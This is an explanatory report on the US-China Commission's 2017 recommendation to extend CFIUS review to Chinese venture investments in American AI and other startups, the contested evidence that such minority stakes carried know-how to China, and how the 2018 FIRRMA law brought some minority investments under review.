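# The US-China Commission's 2017 proposal to review Chinese venture investment in AI and other emerging technologies

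## What the Commission recommended in 2017

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission, or USCC) is an advisory body that the US Congress created in October 2000 to monitor and report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. In November 2017 the Commission advised Congress to update the law behind the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Among other changes, the Commission wanted CFIUS to review the venture capital funds, joint ventures and licensing deals through which Chinese parties could gain access to American assets. Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, and CFIUS had no power to review most of it at the time. The Commission explained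 its concerns about artificial intelligence and other technologies in a different chapter of the same report.

Each of the four party leaders in Congress picks three of the twelve commissioners for two-year terms, as Rabinowitz, Fischer and colleagues (2016), lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, told clients after the previous year's report. The commissioners hold hearings and take briefings, some classified, but they cannot issue rules or stop a deal. Congress can ignore their recommendations and sometimes has. The Commission had earlier proposed that CFIUS look beyond national security, but Rabinowitz and colleagues noted that Congress had not adopted the idea. Sixteen members had, however, asked the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, to consider it.

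USCC's *2017 Report to Congress* (2017) drew on seven public hearings and 60 expert witnesses, and all 12 commissioners voted to submit it. It contained 26 recommendations. The Commission singled out ten as particularly significant, according to *China Commission Recommends Action to Address Security Concerns from Chinese Investments* (2017) by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group for domestic industry. The Alliance's account begins with the CFIUS proposal.

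### How CFIUS reviewed a deal

The Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The committee's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2016 and 2017 describes the procedure it followed at the time.

A case normally began when the foreign buyer and the American company chose to file a notice, which the law generally did not require. Once CFIUS cleared a deal, the parties had a "safe harbor," meaning that neither the committee nor the president would reopen it except in unusual circumstances. Not filing was risky because CFIUS could open a case itself, even after the deal had closed, if it thought the transaction could raise security concerns.

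After receiving a notice, the agencies had 30 days for a first review. If they needed longer, they could start an investigation of up to 45 more days. They cleared a deal when they found no security concern, when other laws adequately addressed the concern, or when the parties accepted conditions that resolved it. If no conditions could resolve the concern, CFIUS referred the deal to the president, unless the parties abandoned it first. The president then had 15 days to decide, and could block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it had already bought.

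In 2015 CFIUS reviewed 143 transactions and investigated 66 of them. The caseload grew to 172 notices and 79 investigations in 2016, and to 237 notices and 172 investigations in 2017. These figures cover buyers from every country. CFIUS counted only three presidential decisions among 1,179 notices from 2009 through 2017. One, in 2016, stopped a Chinese-owned buyer from taking over the US business of the German company Aixtron. Another, in 2017, stopped the purchase of Lattice Semiconductor by a firm ultimately owned by the China Venture Capital Fund Corporation. Despite the owner's name, that deal was a takeover of the whole company, not a venture investment.

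More deals ended before they reached the president. In 2017, parties withdrew 24 notices and abandoned their transactions, either because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because the parties would not accept the ones it proposed. This had happened three times in 2016.

### The control test

All of this applied only to a "covered transaction", meaning one that could result in foreign control of a US business. Rules that took effect in December 2008, published in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Regulations Pertaining to Mergers, Acquisitions, and Takeovers by Foreign Persons* (2012), defined control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, whether or not the investor used that power. Important matters included the sale of the company's principal assets, the closing or moving of its research facilities, its significant contracts,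 the appointment of senior managers, and its policies on non-public technical information.

No fixed percentage of shares settled the question. A legal commentary on Mondaq stressed that the regulators had left out bright lines on purpose, and that a stake of 10 percent or less was safe only when the investor was purely passive. The power to block a key decision counted as well as the power to make one, a point that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb drew out in *Recent Revisions to Exon-Florio National Security Reviews*. (Exon-Florio is an older name for the statute behind CFIUS.) The regulations came with worked examples, and several of them bear directly on venture investment:

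| Investor's holding | Rights attached | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent of a company | Can terminate its significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent of a company | Can veto the dismissal of senior executives, among other vetoes | Yes |
| 13 percent of a company | One of seven board seats, plus standard minority protections | No |
| 49 percent of a fund, as limited partner | No say in the fund's decisions | No |
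| 49 percent of a fund, as limited partner | Can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards | Yes |

The 13 percent investor looks much like an ordinary venture investor. The "standard minority protections" are defensive rights, such as the power to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, or to buy newly issued shares so that the investor's percentage does not shrink. None of them amounted to control under the rules. A limited partner, who supplies money to a fund but normally does not manage it, was even further from having control. In the Code of Federal Regulations example, the general partner held 2 percent of the partnership but controlled it alone because that partner made all the decisions.

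Access to information did not by itself amount to control under CFIUS's test. An investor who could set a company's policy on proprietary information controlled the company, but a board member who could read that information and held one vote in seven did not. The typical license was excluded for the same reason, since it lets a foreign firm use a technology while the American owner keeps running its own business. Some venture deals did meet the test, because a Chinese investor who negotiated strong vetoes could acquire control with a stake of less than 10 percent. But a fund could usually stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction by forgoing those vetoes, and it could still learn a good deal about the company.

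The Commission thought that the CFIUS statute needed updating to meet current security risks. John Cornyn, the Senate sponsor of the bill that became FIRRMA, the 2018 law on foreign investment review, also thought the existing system was outdated. The Commission was concerned about Chinese industrial policy as a whole as well as single deals. *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* (2017), the technology chapter of the same report, quoted Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He warned that Chinese policymakers meant to supply their home market with advanced Chinese products while keeping free access to markets abroad.

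The caseload is not enough to determine whether CFIUS needed reform, because the statistics cover only transactions that met the control test. They show that the committee examined those deals closely and that some buyers withdrew under pressure. But a Chinese fund with 8 percent of a startup and no vetoes would not appear in them, so the committee could have handled its own cases well and still missed any risks from smaller stakes.

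### From state-owned buyers to access

The Commission's proposal a year earlier was simpler. The first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* (2016) was an amendment to bar Chinese state-owned enterprises from acquiring US companies or otherwise gaining effective control of them. Fortune's *Congressional Panel Wants to Ban Chinese State Ownership of U.S. Companies* (2016) described this as essentially a blanket ban on purchases by such firms. The proposal did not change what counted as control, so a state-owned company could still have taken a small stake without special rights. Private Chinese buyers would have faced the same review as before.

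Rabinowitz and colleagues reported that the commissioners saw only a "thin line" between state-owned and private companies in China, since the government could steer a private firm through ownership stakes, state bank loans, board appointments or pressure on shareholders. If the commissioners were right, a rule based on formal state ownership would miss many of the buyers it was meant to cover.

The 2017 version was far broader. Recommendation 1 in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* advises Congress to consider legislation updating the CFIUS statute, and offers nine changes for it to weigh:

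- a ban on the acquisition of US assets by entities that the Chinese state owns or controls, including sovereign wealth funds
- mandatory review whenever any other Chinese entity acquires a controlling interest in US assets
- review of "greenfield" investments, in which a Chinese-controlled entity sets up a new operation in the United States instead of buying an existing one
- a wider definition of control, to take in joint ventures, venture capital funds, licensing agreements and other arrangements
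- a ban on any acquisition or investment that would confer control over critical technologies or infrastructure
- a test of whether a Chinese acquisition brings the United States a net economic benefit
- for media companies, an assessment of the buyer's record of following Chinese Communist Party propaganda objectives and of its potential to influence American opinion
- an independent panel, with members whom Congress would appoint, to review the work of CFIUS continuously
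- a right for any member agency of CFIUS to bring a transaction up for review and investigation

Several of these recommendations would have changed how CFIUS worked and what it was for. Mandatory review would have replaced a system that relied mostly on voluntary notices. The economic benefit test revived an older idea that Congress had not acted on. It would have given CFIUS a second purpose, since the committee reviewed deals only for national security.

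The important change for venture investment is the wider definition of control, which would cover arrangements that enable Chinese entities "to access and/or determine the disposition of any asset". The power to determine the disposition of assets is close to the existing test, because someone who can decide what happens to a company's assets already has power over important matters. The access criterion is new, and access alone would be enough, whatever the asset's size or sensitivity. The 13 percent investor with one board seat would probably have control under this definition if the seat came with a view of the company's technology. A limited partner who received only financial returns might still fall outside the definition, but one who received technical reports on the fund's companies would fall within it.

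### When access counts as control

On its own, the wider definition would only have brought more deals before CFIUS, which could then have cleared them, attached conditions or sent them to the president. If Congress had also adopted the ban on investments that confer control over critical technologies, some of those deals could have been prohibited.

Suppose a private Chinese fund wants to buy 5 percent of an American software company, with no vetoes or board seat but with a right to see technical progress reports. Under the 2008 regulations, the fund would not control the company, so CFIUS would have no jurisdiction. Under the Commission's definition, the right to see the reports would count as access to an asset, and therefore as control. If the company's software was on the list of critical technologies, the ban would then block the investment. CFIUS would not consider whether this particular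 fund posed a risk, or whether the company could solve the problem by withholding the reports.

The Commission did not state this consequence, but it follows from reading the two parts together, and the wording favors that reading because both parts put "control" in quotation marks. The sentence about the list goes further. Under it, the listed technologies would "not be eligible for acquisition or investment by any Chinese entities", which, read literally, rules out even a passive stake with no access to anything. A drafter in Congress would have had to choose between banning investments that confer control and banning all Chinese investment in listed fields. Congress could also have adopted the wider definition without the ban, leaving venture stakes legal but subject to review. The Commission had asked Congress only to "consider" each item.

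The proposal's scope therefore depended largely on the list, which the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and Defense were to prepare and update regularly. The only criterion was the protection of US economic and national security interests. CFIUS already had a definition of critical technologies, but it was based on existing export control lists, which covered arms, certain dual-use goods, nuclear equipment, and dangerous biological agents and toxins. The Commission's list would have been separate, and the three departments could have included technologies that no export rule yet covered.

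Recommendation 1 mentions neither AI nor early-stage companies. The ban would have covered a Chinese investment in an AI startup only if the departments had listed AI, or the kind of AI the startup made. The Commission's technology chapter described AI as supporting nearly every sector of the modern economy, so listing AI as a whole could have closed a large part of the American technology industry to Chinese investment. A narrower entry could have missed the general-purpose research that concerned the Commission.

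In the technology chapter, the Commission also discussed Chinese investment in American AI startups, along with research institutes, partnerships and the hiring of American talent. Neither of the chapter's two recommendations concerns CFIUS. In Recommendation 25, the Commission asked Congress to have the National Science and Technology Council, a White House coordinating body, identify gaps in US technological development relative to China and then write a strategic plan, updated every two years. Under Recommendation 26, the FBI, working with the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, would expand its outreach to academics, businesses, venture capitalists and startups in dual-use fields, those with both civilian and military applications. The outreach would cover the risks of Chinese investors and partners, the Chinese government's talent recruitment programs, and ways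 to prevent industrial and cyber espionage. It would impose no new legal duties, and founders could still accept Chinese investment after hearing the FBI's warning.

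## The evidence that venture stakes carried AI know-how to China

The case for reviewing small stakes depends on a chain of events. A Chinese investor buys shares in an American startup during a funding round and also gets a board seat, an observer seat (whose holder attends board meetings without voting), or at least the progress reports that startups send to their backers. It learns what the company is building, which approaches have failed and who the best engineers are. It can also introduce the company to customers and manufacturers in China, which gives it some influence over the choice of partners. The investor then passes what it has learned to a Chinese firm, and the knowledge may go on to reach the Chinese military. Economists call know-how that spreads this way, without anyone selling it, a knowledge spillover.

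In 2017 there was good evidence that Chinese investors were joining far more American funding rounds than they had a few years earlier. There was also good evidence that the Chinese government wanted foreign technology and wanted civilian firms to share it with the military. The claim that these investments carried technology to China rested mostly on inference. Neither the Commission's technology chapter nor the Pentagon study discussed below documents a case in which a minority stake carried AI know-how from an American startup to a Chinese firm.

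### The Commission's examples

Chinese firms invested in at least 51 American AI companies from 2010 to 2016, according to the US-China Commission, which took the number from a May 2017 New York Times article. The count does not show how large the stakes were, what rights came with them or what, if anything, the investors learned.

The Commission gave four examples. In two of them, the Chinese search company Baidu acquired xPerception, which made visual perception software and hardware, and Kitt.ai, a language-processing firm. These deals show Baidu's interest in American AI, but they have no bearing on whether CFIUS needed power over smaller stakes, because it could already review takeovers. In the third, Tencent and several other Chinese investors put money into Oben, a "personal AI" firm. All three deals took place in 2017, after the period that the count of 51 covers.

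The Boston startup Neurala made software for unmanned systems, drawing on technology that the US Air Force and NASA had used. The New York Times' *China Bets on Sensitive U.S. Start-Ups, Worrying the Pentagon* reported that Neurala turned to a Chinese investment firm for money after getting little response from the American military. PYMNTS's *Chinese Investment In Neurala, Others, Worries US* identified the firm as Haiyin Capital, which was backed by the state-run Everbright Group. Haiyin supplied an undisclosed part of a funding round of only $1.2 million.

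Defense Group Inc., the contractor that wrote *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development* (2016) for the Commission, argued in late 2016 that Haiyin's investment could give China access to Neurala's underlying technology. Neurala's chief executive, Massimiliano Versace, said the company had taken care to keep its source code and other important technical information from Haiyin. If so, the investment did not provide that access. There is no public evidence that Haiyin obtained the technology, and no independent confirmation that Neurala's precautions worked. The strongest example of a minority investment in the Commission's chapter therefore establishes little more than that a state-backed investor bought a stake in a company with military customers.

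### Whether China was "on par"

The Commission's main finding on AI was that China, led by Baidu, was "now on par with the United States". It named five contributing causes, including investment in American startups and Chinese government support.

The body of the chapter is more cautious. It describes the United States as still leading in AI patent applications, number of AI firms and funding, with China quickly closing the gap. The Commission also cited Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google executive who ran the Chinese venture firm Sinovation. Lee thought that American firms had a two-year head start in driverless cars and that the most advanced research was still American. The best evidence for parity was a Baidu speech system that produced a nearly human voice more than 400 times faster than Google DeepMind's.

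A summary table in the chapter puts AI under "close competition", which fits this evidence better than "on par" does. The Commission listed six factors behind its ratings, including market share and scientific citations. Its own text put the United States ahead on three of them (patents, firms and funding).

Other measures supported the finding better. In testimony to the House in July 2018, Kania (2018), an analyst of Chinese military technology, reported that China's AI publications had become the world's most cited as early as 2013. Chinese AI startups received nearly half of global startup funding in 2017, more than American ones. Kania also said that Chinese companies appeared to be overtaking American ones in AI patent applications, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account from a year earlier.

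Even if China had caught up, venture stakes may not have been the reason. The Commission reported that Chinese local governments had pledged more than $7 billion for AI, while the US federal government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. China also had many engineers and a huge home market. The Commission did not estimate how much each of the five causes it listed had contributed, so its finding on parity cannot support a claim about any one of them.

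The Commission wrote cautiously about whether this know-how would reach China's military. It said the close integration of civilian and military development "raises concerns" that technology American firms share with Chinese partners "could be transferred" to China's armed forces. Chinese policy gave grounds for the concern. The Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020 encouraged technology, people and capital to flow between the economic and defense sectors, and in January 2017 the Communist Party set up a commission under Xi Jinping to deepen that exchange. These policies show only what Beijing wanted. The US-China Commission also acknowledged that Chinese involvement in American AI was creating jobs, funding startups and contributing to new discoveries.

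### What the Pentagon study counted

The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, made the fullest case about venture capital in a study that circulated inside the government in 2017. Michael Brown, a former chief executive of the security company Symantec, and Pavneet Singh, a former White House economic official, wrote the study. The public version is Brown and Singh (2018), *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*.

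They searched CB Insights, a commercial database, for funding rounds in American startups that included at least one investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. They found 537 such investors, a group that ranged from individuals to internet companies and government funds, and 1,201 rounds between January 2010 and October 2017. The growth was steep until 2015:

| Year | Rounds with a Chinese investor | Total value of those rounds |
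|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 118 | $1.17 billion |
| 2014 | 187 | $3.24 billion |
| 2015 | 271 | $11.52 billion |
| 2016 | 273 | $6.19 billion |
| 2017 (to October) | 218 | $6.10 billion |

The study's best-known statistic is that deals involving Chinese investors made up 10 to 16 percent of the dollar value of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017, against an average of 6 percent from 2010 to 2015. The executive summary wrongly says that Chinese investors took part in those percentages "of all venture deals." The body of the study shows that the percentages refer to dollars, since the $11.5 billion in the table was almost 16 percent of the $72 billion that all technology deals raised in 2015. *Exploring China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a page from the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the federal program in which Brown served, still describes the figure as a share of deals.

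The dollar totals also overstate Chinese investment, because they include money from the other investors in each round. If a Chinese fund puts $1 million into a $50 million round, the total rises by $50 million. Magic Leap, which made augmented reality headsets, raised $798.5 million in February 2016 from a group that included Alibaba, and that round made up about 13 percent of the year's total.

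Brown and Singh roughly estimated that China itself contributed $3 billion to $4 billion to early-stage deals in 2015. If that estimate covers the same deals, the Chinese share of the money was about 4 to 6 percent, not 16 percent. Yet an appendix ranks China as a source of $24 billion in investment from 2015 to 2017, a figure that is the sum of the round totals for those years.

For the argument about know-how, though, the number of rounds may matter more than their value, because a fund with a small stake and a board seat can learn more than one that invests a large sum but takes no further part. The number of rounds with Chinese investors rose by two in 2016, even as their value dropped by nearly half. The database recorded who joined each round, so it could show how often Chinese investors had a chance to learn something. The study has no count of board seats, observer seats or information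 rights.

Chinese investors joined 81 AI funding rounds worth about $1.3 billion, or 7 percent of all the rounds in the study and 4 percent of their value. Of these, 69 took place in 2014 or later. AI's true share is probably higher, since companies in other categories, such as the self-driving car developer Zoox, also depended on AI.

### From investment to transfer

Brown and Singh argued that China's political system tied these investments to national strategy. They wrote that the Communist Party's control "ensures that investments support national goals", although the economy was too large for Beijing to coordinate everything.

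Their most direct evidence is an appendix on five government-backed funds in Silicon Valley. Westlake Ventures, owned by the city of Hangzhou, had $66 million, but $50 million of that had not yet been approved to leave China. Westlake and ZGC Capital, which belonged indirectly to 17 state-owned enterprises, had both invested mainly in other venture funds. A third fund had made no investments yet, and a fourth fund's only listed investment was an office building in San Francisco. Much of the money most clearly linked to the state had therefore not gone directly into startups.

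The study's best example of an investor using its position is Quixey, a Silicon Valley startup that built technology for searching inside mobile apps. Alibaba was both a large investor in Quixey and a major customer. According to Brown and Singh, Alibaba refused to pay for a custom contract, then used Quixey's resulting cash shortage to win favorable financing terms. That left it better placed to bid for the company or its technology later. The episode is evidence that an investor can gain leverage without controlling the company. Brown and Singh did not report that Alibaba took the technology or that the Chinese government was involved. They also acknowledged that there were "not enough examples" to say that China had a standard strategy for combining investment with other methods.

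Much of the study covers cyber theft, industrial espionage, talent recruitment, and Chinese students in American universities. The evidence of actual loss is much stronger for these methods than for venture stakes, and includes hackers' theft of source code and weapons designs. A review of venture stakes would not have stopped most of those losses.

Brown and Singh described a separate harm that requires no transfer of know-how. Once a startup has accepted Chinese money, it is "potentially off-limits" to the Pentagon, so the military may lose access to a useful product. Defense Group had raised the same worry about Neurala. This harm was plausible, but it came from the Pentagon's own caution, and officials might have had less reason to stay away if they could find out exactly what rights an investor held.

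Reform of CFIUS was one of four defensive measures in the study, along with export controls, immigration policy for foreign students and more counterintelligence. The last appendix lists the kinds of deals CFIUS could not review. The Commission also wanted to close most of these gaps, but the appendix adds others, such as assets bought out of bankruptcy. It also criticizes how CFIUS handled the cases it did review, because Congress had provided no dedicated funding and the government had assigned nobody to monitor the conditions that companies accepted in return for approval.

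An earlier draft of the study was more specific than the public version, which leaves open which technologies to protect. Fortune's *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI*, a Reuters story from June 2017, reported that the draft called for a Pentagon list of critical technologies and restrictions on Chinese investment in them. The Commission proposed something similar five months later.

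### Sheehan's critique

Matt Sheehan, who wrote about Chinese technology for the think tank MacroPolo, made the most detailed challenge in *Does Chinese Venture Capital in Silicon Valley Threaten US Tech Advantage?* (2018), which appeared a month after the DIUx study became public. He correctly described the 16 percent as a share of funding, and pointed out that the totals counted entire funding rounds, so Chinese investors had probably supplied only a fraction of the money.

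He also found that Brown and Singh had misdescribed Hax, which they profiled with Sinovation as one of two "Chinese venture firms". Hax is an accelerator, a program that gives young companies a little money and a few months of intensive help. It brought hardware startups to Shenzhen to build prototypes, but Europeans had founded it and still ran it. Its backer was SOSV, a global venture firm that the study wrongly placed in Shenzhen.

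The mistake may have affected the study's deal counts. In the study, Hax accounts for 14 of 29 deals "involving Chinese investors" between 2014 and 2016. The 29 are probably robotics deals alone, because the study's robotics chart is consistent with that total, while its chart of all deals shows 731 for the same years. If so, nearly half of the robotics deals counted as Chinese in those years may have been included because of an accelerator under European management, unless another Chinese investor also took part. The effect on the overall total of 1,201 deals would be small.

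The dispute over Sinovation is about judgment. Brown and Singh cited awards from China's science ministry and a Beijing city commission as evidence of "government sponsorship". Sheehan answered that Chinese authorities give such titles freely, even to water parks and temples, and that most of the money in Sinovation's US funds came from American organizations. He disclosed that he had worked on a research project with Lee, the firm's founder, which is a reason to treat his defense of Sinovation with some care but does not affect the error about Hax.

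Sheehan objected mainly to the study's reasoning. The Chinese government wanted American technology, and Chinese funds were investing in American startups, so the study concluded that the funds were part of the government's effort. He thought the facts were compatible with this conclusion but did not prove it. In his view, the study made almost no attempt to explain how stakes without control moved technology to China. The text of the study supports him. Its closest thing to an example is Quixey, but the result it describes there is a stronger bargaining position rather than a transfer of technology.

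Sheehan accepted much of the rest. He called the surge in Chinese investment "an undisputed fact", agreed that the technologies had military uses, and considered the study's account of China's wider transfer effort prescient. He also acknowledged that state-backed funds had arrived in Silicon Valley, although his contacts there told him that the funds struggled to get into good deals. He expected that the United States would need new controls on Chinese technology investment, but worried that broad controls would cut startups off from Shenzhen's factories and engineers, to whom Chinese investors often introduced them.

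That last argument also partly supports the other side. If Chinese investors are valuable because they connect startups with Chinese manufacturers and partners, they influence whom a startup works with, and a company that develops its product in Shenzhen will have to show parts of the design to people there. Sheehan thought the exchange was worth having, but someone more worried about the Chinese military could accept his description and reach the opposite conclusion.

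Brown and Singh do not appear to have published a reply, but both later repeated their broader case. In WHYY's *China makes a big play in Silicon Valley*, Brown, by then head of the Defense Innovation Unit, called China's approach systematic, long-term and well funded. Singh co-wrote *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019), which lists investment in advanced companies among China's legal means of extracting technology. Sheehan had asked whether venture funds were carrying out such a strategy, without disputing that China had one.

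The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against transfer through venture stakes than it may seem, because hardly anyone could have documented them. Brown and Singh noted that the US government did not monitor venture investment. An investor who learns something at a board meeting and mentions it to a colleague in Beijing may break no law, and leaves no stolen file for investigators to trace. Hannas and Chang, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, later judged that the main practices behind AI-related transfer to China were not illegal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, were unknown outside China. *Untangling the Web*, by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, likewise described many of the legal routes as poorly understood and monitored by Western intelligence agencies. Congress therefore did not know how much know-how venture stakes carried when it had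 to decide what to do about them.

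## How the 2018 law brought minority investments under review

President Trump signed FIRRMA on August 13, 2018, nine months after the Commission's report, and the law let CFIUS review some minority investments for the first time. Senators had introduced the bill a week before the report came out, so the Commission's recommendation cannot have prompted it.

### Who moved first

In the fall of 2016, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, assigned a staff member, David Hanke, to find gaps in CFIUS's powers. Hanke (2021) dated the start of FIRRMA to that assignment in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Cornyn previewed his bill at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, on June 22, 2017 (JD Supra), when the DIUx study was already circulating in draft. According to the Council's transcript, *Foreign Investments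 and National Security*, he cited the Pentagon's findings and said CFIUS should be able to review minority investments and overseas joint ventures.

On September 14 the Senate Banking Committee held its first hearing on CFIUS in a decade, one day after Trump blocked the Lattice deal. The printed record, *Examining the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), lists the DIUx study among its additional material. Cornyn and nine other senators, including the California Democrat Dianne Feinstein, introduced FIRRMA on November 8. The USCC published its report on November 15.

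The bill's sponsors credited sources other than the Commission. Their press release, Vote Smart's *Cornyn, Feinstein, Burr Introduce Bill to Strengthen the CFIUS Review Process* (2017), quotes the defense secretary, the attorney general and two intelligence chiefs, but not the Commission. At a hearing in January 2018, Mike Crapo, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that the DIUx study "is credited as being the catalyst" for much of the push for reform, according to the committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019). Hanke, speaking to the Commission itself, called the study one of the bill's "analytical underpinnings". His list of those consulted on the bill included CFIUS officials, foreign governments and think tanks, but not the Commission.

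Cornyn (2018), in *Testimony of Sen. John Cornyn*, named Larry Wortzel, a member of the Commission, among the bill's supporters. This is the only visible link between the Commission and the bill, and it is evidence of agreement rather than influence. The Commission had been asking for changes to CFIUS for years, and a Senate office could have used its work without saying so, but the influence that people in Congress acknowledged was the Pentagon's.

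The confusion between deals and dollars in the DIUx study also reached Congress. Hanke was still describing the 10 to 16 percent figure as a share of "all venture deals" in 2021. Scott Kupor had told senators in 2018 that Chinese investors took part in 260 of 8,076 American venture deals in 2017, or 3.2 percent (*Written Testimony of Scott Kupor*). Kupor was managing partner of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and chaired the National Venture Capital Association, so he had an interest in a low number, but his count came from PitchBook, a commercial database.

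### What Congress took and what it left out

Cornyn had rejected parts of the Commission's program before the Commission published it. In his June speech he promised that the bill would not ban Chinese investment or make CFIUS consider economic security. Congress adopted none of the nine items in USCC's first recommendation in full:

| The Commission's proposal | FIRRMA as enacted |
|---|---|
| Ban on acquisitions by Chinese state entities | Rejected, though some investors with government owners must file |
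| Mandatory review of other Chinese takeovers | Weaker: filing is compulsory for certain deals, from any country |
| Review of greenfield investments | Weaker: review of property deals at ports and near sensitive government sites |
| Wider definition of control | Partly adopted: the definition stays, but a new category covers some minority investments |
| Ban on control of listed technologies | Rejected: CFIUS reviews such deals case by case |
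| Net economic benefit test | Rejected |
| Propaganda test for media buyers | Rejected, though Congress asked for a briefing on foreign efforts to influence democratic institutions |
| Independent panel to oversee CFIUS | Rejected |
| Right of any member agency to bring up a deal | No separate right, but CFIUS must look for deals that nobody filed |

Congress explicitly disagreed with the economic test. Its *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* includes a non-binding statement that CFIUS should not weigh the national interest unless national security is involved.

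The greenfield provision is much narrower than the Commission's. A summary of the original bill, *Notable Provisions in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)*, explained that the bill was meant to close the loophole without sending every new foreign operation to CFIUS. A Chinese company that opened an AI laboratory in an office park, away from any port or military base, would generally not be subject to CFIUS review.

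The hardest fight was over joint ventures. The bill's original text, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), covered an American company that contributed both intellectual property and "associated support" to a foreign partner, unless the partner was an ordinary customer. A patent license alone would not have been covered, because Cornyn meant to leave transfers of only intellectual property to the export control system. He wanted to cover the know-how that lets a partner reproduce what an American factory does. Hanke recalled that American technology companies with large operations in China fought the clause until its supporters had to drop it.

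The final law covers a takeover carried out through a joint venture if it could result in foreign control. It defines an investment as the purchase of equity, so a license that comes without shares doesn't count. CFIUS can still examine an arrangement that the parties designed to evade review. Congress relied on export controls for other technology transfers through licenses and joint ventures.

The House passed the compromise on July 26, 2018, and the Senate on August 1, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2018), which called it somewhat less sweeping than the original bill. Most of the changes after November 2017 therefore moved the legislation further from the Commission's position, which is another reason to doubt that the report had much effect on the law.

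### The test for a minority stake

FIRRMA keeps the old definition of control and adds a separate category called "other investment". The investment must be in a business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The later regulations call such a company a TID US business, from the initials of technology, infrastructure and data. The foreign investor must also obtain at least one of these rights:

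- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat or observer position on the board, or the right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data

An investor needs only one of the rights listed in the law to bring a deal under CFIUS, so an observer seat is enough even if the observer never sees a design document. The size of the stake makes no difference, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFIUS Reform* (2018) pointed out. Technical information here means what someone would need to design or make a critical technology, or to understand how critical infrastructure works. It does not include figures on a company's financial performance.

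The 2018 law's test is much narrower than the Commission's idea of control, which would have included access to "any asset." It is also narrower than the bill Cornyn introduced, which would have let CFIUS review a stake in a critical technology company merely because the investor saw nontechnical information that other shareholders did not, or also had a strategic partnership with the company.

Cornyn said in June 2017 that filing would remain voluntary. The law made it mandatory in some cases, but let the parties file a short declaration, generally no more than five pages, instead of a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot decide based on the declaration alone.

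Parties to a deal must file with CFIUS if a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor and the investor is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID US business. Congress let CFIUS define "substantial" but specified that a voting stake below 10 percent does not qualify. A state-backed fund buying 8 percent of a startup would not have to file under this rule, although CFIUS could still review the deal. Congress also let CFIUS require declarations for other investments in companies with critical technologies.

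CFIUS used that power almost at once, starting a pilot program in November 2018 that made declarations mandatory for foreign investments in critical technology companies in 27 industries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2019) described the program as a way to deal with immediate concerns while officials prepared more permanent rules. The Treasury proposed the full rules in September 2019, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). The Georgetown Law Technology Review reported that they took effect on February 13, 2020. Since October 2020, the filing duty for critical technology has depended mainly on whether the company would need a US license to export its technology to the investor, which is more often the case for Chinese investors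 than for British ones.

### The limited partner problem

Kupor thought the bill as introduced could subject investors to review even if they learned almost nothing about the startups. A fund's limited partners include universities, pension plans and wealthy families, some of them foreign. He said they received mainly financial reports. He also said the general partner, who often sat on the startups' boards, had a duty to keep those companies' secrets and would lose money if they leaked.

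The bill did not specify how CFIUS should treat a fund with foreign limited partners. Kupor worried that a single foreign limited partner might make the whole fund count as foreign, so that it would have to file whenever it invested in a critical technology company. A fund might even file as a precaution when it raised its money, years before some of the startups it would back existed. Clearance could take four months or more, while founders often chose their investors within weeks.

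Congress responded with an exception for investment funds. A foreign limited partner may sit on a fund's advisory committee without bringing the fund's investments under the new category, provided that:

- an American general partner, or an equivalent manager who is not foreign, has exclusive management of the fund
- neither the committee nor the limited partner can control the fund's investments or its decisions about the companies it owns
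- the limited partner cannot on its own hire, dismiss or set the pay of the general partner
- the committee seat gives the limited partner no material nonpublic technical information

A limited partner with no committee seat, no technical information and no say in decisions would not need the exception, because it has none of the rights in the basic test. The exception protects limited partners with a committee seat, which might otherwise be taken for a board seat. It also covers much of what Kupor asked for, and Congress dropped the language about nontechnical information that he had criticized.

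Kupor did not get an exemption for small direct stakes. His example was a foreign company that put up a quarter of a $50 million round and ended up with 5 percent of a startup. He told the senators that such an investor "will not have access to sensitive information", but a 5 percent stake doesn't guarantee that. A startup can give a small shareholder an observer seat or a technical briefing if it wants the money badly enough, so Congress was right to base the test on the investor's rights.

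### When an AI company is covered

FIRRMA defines critical technologies using the export control lists that CFIUS already relied on, plus any "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a companion law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It does not list AI as a critical technology. The regulation, eCFR's *Critical technologies*, still defined the term this way on June 16, 2026.

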